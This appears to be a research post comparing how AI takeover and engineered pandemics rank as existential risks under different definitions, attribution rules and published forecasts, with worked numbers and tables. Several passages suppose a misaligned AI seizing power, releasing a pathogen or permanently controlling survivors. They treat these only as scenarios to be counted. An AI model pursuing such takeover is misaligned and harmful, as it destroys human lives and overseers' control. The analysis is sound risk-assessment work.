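A person who kills everyone with the help of an obedient AI model has caused human extinction, but no AI has seized control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system working as intended. If "aligned" only means that a model does what its user wants, better alignment might therefore do little to stop misuse.

Counting misuse as AI risk therefore raises the score for "AI" but not for "AI takeover". In the invented example, switching from the deciding-agent rule to the necessary-factor rule raises "AI" from 3% to 4.5%, while "AI takeover" stays at 3%. With different numbers, "AI" could rank above engineered pandemics while "AI takeover" ranked below them, so someone who says that AI is the largest existential risk might mostly be worried about pandemics.

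Published estimates use "AI" in different ways. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is for unaligned AI, so a plague that a terrorist made with an obedient model would fit better under his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. Anthropic also assesses weapons misuse separately from misaligned models acting on their own, so its "low" rating for one doesn't cover the other.

If a power-seeking AI releases a pathogen, the resulting pandemic usually belongs under takeover, but not always. An AI that killed everyone with a pathogen and then broke down would have caused human extinction without taking over. If a person started a pandemic that weakened governments so much that an AI later seized power, that would be a takeover even though the AI had no part in the attack.

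The immediate-cause rule also works poorly when the loss that matters isn't deaths. Suppose an AI releases a pathogen that kills half of humanity, then takes permanent control of the survivors. Under a mass-death definition, it makes some sense to classify this as a pandemic. Under a potential-based definition, it belongs under AI takeover, because humanity could have recovered from the pandemic but not from the AI's permanent control.

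## Which choices put AI below engineered pandemics, worked with numbers

If AI takeover starts out as the likelier catastrophe, a definition can put it below engineered pandemics only by excluding a larger share of takeovers than of pandemics. Suppose only extinction counts. Let p_A be the probability of an AI takeover and e_A its extinction share, and let p_B and e_B be the matching figures for catastrophes that engineered pandemics cause. AI takeover leads when

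p_A × e_A > p_B × e_B

The ranking depends only on the ratio between the two risks, so general scepticism about existential risk doesn't change it. *Exaggerating the risks part 13* argues that most events carry an existential risk of about one in ten billion or less, so even Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics needs strong evidence. Someone who cut all of Ord's figures by the same factor for this reason would get a much lower total but the same ranking.

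### When only extinction counts

Ord estimates the risk from unaligned AI at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3%. Multiplying the AI estimate by the 25% extinction share that Greenblatt gives in Redwood Research's notes yields 2.5%. Pandemics then seem to rank above AI, but this calculation leaves the pandemic estimate unadjusted.

The comparison is unfair because it removes the outcomes with survivors from AI's figure and leaves them in the pandemic figure, which also covers plagues after which civilisation never recovers. With the same discount on both sides, pandemics lead if

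3.33% × e_B > 2.5%, or e_B > 75%

so more than three quarters of the existential catastrophes that engineered pandemics cause would have to kill everyone.

That bar is high, but not absurd. Ord has already excluded plagues from which humanity recovers. The superforecasters' figures include them, so the share of about 1% that those figures imply doesn't apply here. If even a few thousand survivors nearly always rebuild, almost every pandemic in Ord's category kills everyone, and e_B is close to 100%. Someone who thinks recovery is harder should use a lower e_B.

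The AI figures are also mismatched, because Greenblatt's 25% is the share of all takeovers that cause extinction, while Ord's 10% covers only existential catastrophes. If some takeovers leave people alive with a good enough future, Ord's figure already excludes them, and the takeovers it does include are deadlier on average. Suppose a quarter of takeovers turn out that well. Of every 100 takeovers, 75 would then be existential catastrophes, and 25 of those 75, or one third, would cause extinction. AI's extinction risk would rise to a third of 10%, or 3.3%, which equals Ord's whole figure for engineered pandemics.

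Above one third, AI leads on Ord's numbers whatever e_B is. The next table applies other people's extinction shares to Ord's 10%.

| Whose extinction share | Share | AI's extinction risk | Pandemics lead if e_B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 20% | 2% | 60% |
| Greenblatt, original | 25% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Greenblatt, with his later changes | about 34% | 3.4% | not possible |
| Levin, as inferred from his totals | about 78% | 7.8% | not possible |
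| The reader who doubted that AIs would care | 85% to 90% | 8.5% to 9% | not possible |

These shares don't all measure the same thing. MacAskill's, from his comments under Hutchinson's essay, covers disempowerment up to 2100, and Levin's includes outcomes where a tiny captive remnant of humanity survives.

By the same condition, with a 25% extinction share, takeover needs a probability above 4% for AI to exceed the 1% that the tournament's biology experts gave for extinction from engineered pathogens. *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022) reports that MacAskill put the chance of misaligned takeover this century at about 3%, which is below that threshold. Two other estimates are well above it. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevents advanced AI. elifland gave 35%, partly because elifland thought safe systems would be harder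 to build, and a serious failure more likely to end in permanent disempowerment, than Carlsmith did.

elifland also thought that over 90% of misaligned takeovers would cause extinction or have practically the same effect. That can't serve as an extinction share, because "the same effect" includes takeovers that destroy humanity's potential and leave people alive.

### Direct forecasts of extinction

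The superforecasters forecast extinction itself, so their figures need no discount. To bring AI's 0.38% down to the 0.01% for engineered pathogens, someone would have to remove

1 − 0.01 / 0.38 ≈ 97%

of its risk.

An attribution rule that counted AI-started plagues as pandemics would still leave AI well ahead if the forecasters were consistent. Their 0.01% for pandemics should already include those plagues, so at most 0.01 percentage points of AI's 0.38% can overlap with it. Subtracting the overlap from AI leaves it ahead by 37 to 1. Because each transfer lowers one score and raises the other, a tie would require moving only 0.185 points, just under half of AI's figure, but that is still far more than the overlap. Medians need not be consistent in this way, but it would take a very strange set of answers to close so large a gap.

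The gap narrows if we count only the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, whose results Hadshar gives separately. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%, still almost nine times the figure for engineered pathogens from superforecasters as a whole. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a quarter of the biology experts' 1%. Comparing those last two figures would rank pandemics first, but it selects the AI experts by score and not the biologists. High scorers generally gave lower estimates, so the same selection would probably have lowered the biologists' figure too. There were also only five high-scoring AI experts and seven biologists.

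Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, also put AI ahead. Hadshar lists their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 as 1.9%. Williams lists their 2021 estimate for a biological catastrophe as 0.17%. The AI estimate is about 11 times higher, even though it was for extinction and the biological question required the death of only 95% of humanity.

### Published rankings that put pandemics first

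*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) provides the clearest published case of engineered pandemics ranking above AI. Pandemics led AI at a billion deaths and also at a million, where the figures were 30% and 10%. For extinction, AI led pandemics by 5% to 2% and tied for first place with weapons built by molecular nanotechnology.

The order changes because respondents expected a smaller disaster to become a total one more often with AI than with engineered pandemics. Their medians imply that about half of the AI disasters that kill a million people would go on to kill everyone, compared with about 7% of engineered pandemics that kill a million. If the pandemic figure had been above 17%, pandemics would have led for extinction too. The same people answered at all three thresholds, so the change can't come from comparing pessimistic specialists with optimistic ones.

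Sandberg and Bostrom do not report why respondents ranked the hazards as they did. Several respondents called for international bodies to govern biotechnology, and there was much interest in defences against its misuse. Opinions on AI ranged from cutting its funding to running a crash programme to ensure the right people developed it. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If people who dismissed superintelligence skipped that question, AI's figures are too high and the lead of pandemics over AI should be larger.

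Other doubts about AI ranking first don't place pandemics above it. Eevee (2022), in *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, was sceptical of the common belief that AI threatens humanity's future more than any other hazard, and named disinformation and great-power war as other risks that might deserve attention. The challenge is fair, because an argument that AI is very dangerous does not show that it is more dangerous than engineered pandemics without an estimate of the pandemic risk as well.

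MacAskill thought in 2022 that most of the risk came from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Such a war could lead to an AI takeover or the release of a pathogen, so his view depends partly on which cause the risk is attributed to. If war counts as a necessary factor in both, it could rank above AI and pandemics without either becoming less likely. elifland replied that the claim might be technically true on a loose definition of cold war, but gave the wrong impression of how a takeover would probably happen.

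Fodor is an extreme case among Ord's critics. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005% by 2120, a twentieth of the superforecasters' figure for extinction from engineered pathogens. Comparing those two numbers would rank pandemics first, but Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* also reassesses engineered pandemics, beginning with whether a pathogen capable of causing extinction would exist. Someone who accepts Fodor's reasons for doubting AI risk should consider Fodor's doubts about pandemic risk before using another source's pandemic figure.

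### If AI successors are acceptable heirs

MacAskill also objected to grouping AI takeover with extinction risks, because AI agents would carry on civilisation and it was an open question how good theirs would be. Let g be the share of takeovers that leave a future good enough not to count. A virus leaves no heirs, so the pandemic figure stays whole. On Ord's figures, AI falls behind when

10% × (1 − g) < 3.33%, or g > 2/3

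so more than two thirds of takeovers would have to turn out well.

Few people who give numbers put g anywhere near two thirds. elifland thought it at least 95% likely that a misaligned AI civilisation would be bad, which makes g at most 5% and leaves the risk from AI at 9.5% or more. Carlsmith's last premise gives the same result. Barnett doesn't give a value for g, but someone who agrees that the value of alignment is plausibly close to neutral might well put it above two thirds.

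The calculation also makes it look too easy to rank AI below engineered pandemics. Ord accepts non-human successors, so his 10% should already leave out takeovers that he thinks would go well. That means g should cover only the takeovers that Ord counts as catastrophes and the reader does not, and two thirds is a large share of those to disagree about.

Pandemics can rank first more easily under Greaves's version of extinction, which counts only the loss of all intelligent, sentient life that came from Earth. The probability of a takeover that kills everyone is again 2.5%. If half of those takeovers leave sentient machines, AI's score falls to 1.25%, and pandemics lead if e_B is above 37.5%. It probably is if small groups of survivors can usually rebuild. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's expectation that most takeovers leave survivors, and who also accepts sentient machines as successors, has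 a reasonable case for ranking engineered pandemics first over the next century.

### Adding up losses instead of counting catastrophes

If a pandemic in Ord's category destroys all of the future's value, AI has the higher expected loss as long as the average takeover destroys more than a third of that value.

Suppose every takeover leaves a future worth 30% of what we could otherwise expect. The expected loss from AI is then 10% × 0.7 = 7%, more than twice the 3.3% from pandemics. A yes-or-no count gives AI 10% if an event must destroy half of expected value to qualify, and 0% if it must destroy 90%. The stricter threshold therefore puts pandemics first even though AI causes most of the expected loss. This defect in the strict count is a good reason to check any such ranking against expected loss.

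People who care only about those alive today could add up deaths instead. The superforecasters' figures allow a rough calculation. Let x be the average fraction of humanity that dies in a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of people but stops short of extinction, and assume x is the same for every hazard. The expected share of humanity killed by 2100 in catastrophes of at least this size is

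- nuclear war: 0.074% + 3.926% × x
- AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × x
- engineered pathogens: 0.01% + 0.79% × x

AI ranks above engineered pathogens for every value of x. Nuclear war ranks above AI once x exceeds about 14%, which is only slightly more than the 10% an event needs to count. Nuclear war therefore probably ranks first on expected deaths, unless the typical AI catastrophe is much deadlier than the typical nuclear one.

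### A shorter horizon

The tournament has no pathogen forecasts for 2030 at these thresholds, but its other figures show that pandemics could easily outrank AI over so short a period. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. Their figure for engineered pathogens by 2100 is 0.01%, a hundred times higher, so pandemics would rank above AI for 2030 if more than 1% of that risk fell before then. Spreading the risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022 would put about a tenth of it before 2030, or 0.001%, which is ten times the figure for AI and the same as the figure for nuclear war.

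Pathogen risk probably grows as the tools improve, so spreading it evenly over time is too simple, but the risk would have to come extremely late for AI to rank first. The one-in-a-million estimate for AI is the weaker input. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress, and as of December 2026 their figure for 2030 looks far too low.

On these forecasts, engineered pandemics can't rank above AI as an extinction risk by 2050. AI's risk by that date is 0.03%, three times what the superforecasters gave engineered pathogens for the whole period to 2100.

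### Who leads under each choice

Attribution affects Ord's figures more than the superforecasters'. If a third of his AI catastrophes happened through an engineered pathogen, and those were counted under their immediate cause, AI and engineered pandemics would each be at 6.7%. A larger share would put pandemics ahead. Ord's totals don't show how large the share is.

AI-enabled human rule comes close to first place only if determined dictators succeed about half the time, rather than 5% of the time, as 80,000 Hours guesses. Its score could then reach 10%, the same as Ord's figure for AI and about twice Carlsmith's original estimate.

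The table compares AI takeover, AI-enabled human rule, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Participants in the tournament and the 2008 survey estimated the risk of AI causing deaths, not specifically the risk of takeover, so their AI figures may include other AI disasters.

| Choice | Scores | Leader | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost potential, next hundred years | AI 10%, pandemics 3.3%, nuclear 0.1% | AI takeover | One source: Ord |
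| Extinction by 2100 | AI 0.38%, nuclear 0.074%, pandemics 0.01% | AI takeover | One source: superforecasters |
| Over a tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | Nuclear 4%, AI 2.13%, pandemics 0.8% | Nuclear war | One source: superforecasters |
| At least a billion dead by 2100 | Pandemics 10%, nuclear 10%, AI 5% | Pandemics and nuclear war tie | One source: Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Extinction by 2030 | Nuclear 0.001%, pandemics about 0.001%, AI 0.0001% | Nuclear war and pandemics roughly tie | Superforecasters, plus an even spread of pandemic risk |
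| Extinction, 25% of takeovers kill everyone | AI 2.5%, pandemics 1.7% to 3.3% | AI takeover or pandemics | Combined: Ord and Greenblatt, with e_B from 50% to 100% |
| The same, with sentient AI counted as humanity's heirs | AI 1.25%, pandemics 1.7% to 3.3% | Pandemics | Combined, plus an invented 50% chance of sentience |
| Lost potential, 70% of takeovers turn out well | Pandemics 3.3%, AI 3% | Pandemics | Ord, plus an invented share |
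| Loss of 90% of expected value, takeovers leave 30% | Pandemics 3.3%, AI 0% | Pandemics | Ord, plus an invented value |
| Expected loss, takeovers leave 30% | AI 7%, pandemics 3.3% | AI takeover | Ord, plus an invented value |
| Immediate cause, 40% of AI catastrophes use a pathogen | Pandemics 7.3%, AI 6% | Pandemics | Ord, plus an invented share |
| Lost potential, dictators succeed half the time | Human rule up to 10%, AI 5% to 10% | AI takeover or human rule | Combined: 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith and Ord |

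Every row that puts engineered pandemics alone in first place uses at least one invented number. The rows that combine estimates from different people are also only illustrations, partly because those people estimated different events. Greenblatt doesn't count AIs gaining power through honest trade as takeover, and he allows 300 years for extinction, while Ord counts only catastrophes that happen within a century.

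Multiplying one person's probability by another person's extinction share can also give the wrong answer when the same people tend to be pessimistic about both. Suppose a pessimist gives takeover a 19% chance and an extinction share of 45%, and an optimist gives 1% and 5%. Their average probability of takeover is 10% and their average extinction share is 25%, which multiply to 2.5%, below Ord's 3.3% for pandemics. But the pessimist's own estimate of extinction from takeover is 8.55% and the optimist's is 0.05%, which average to 4.3%, above Ord's figure.
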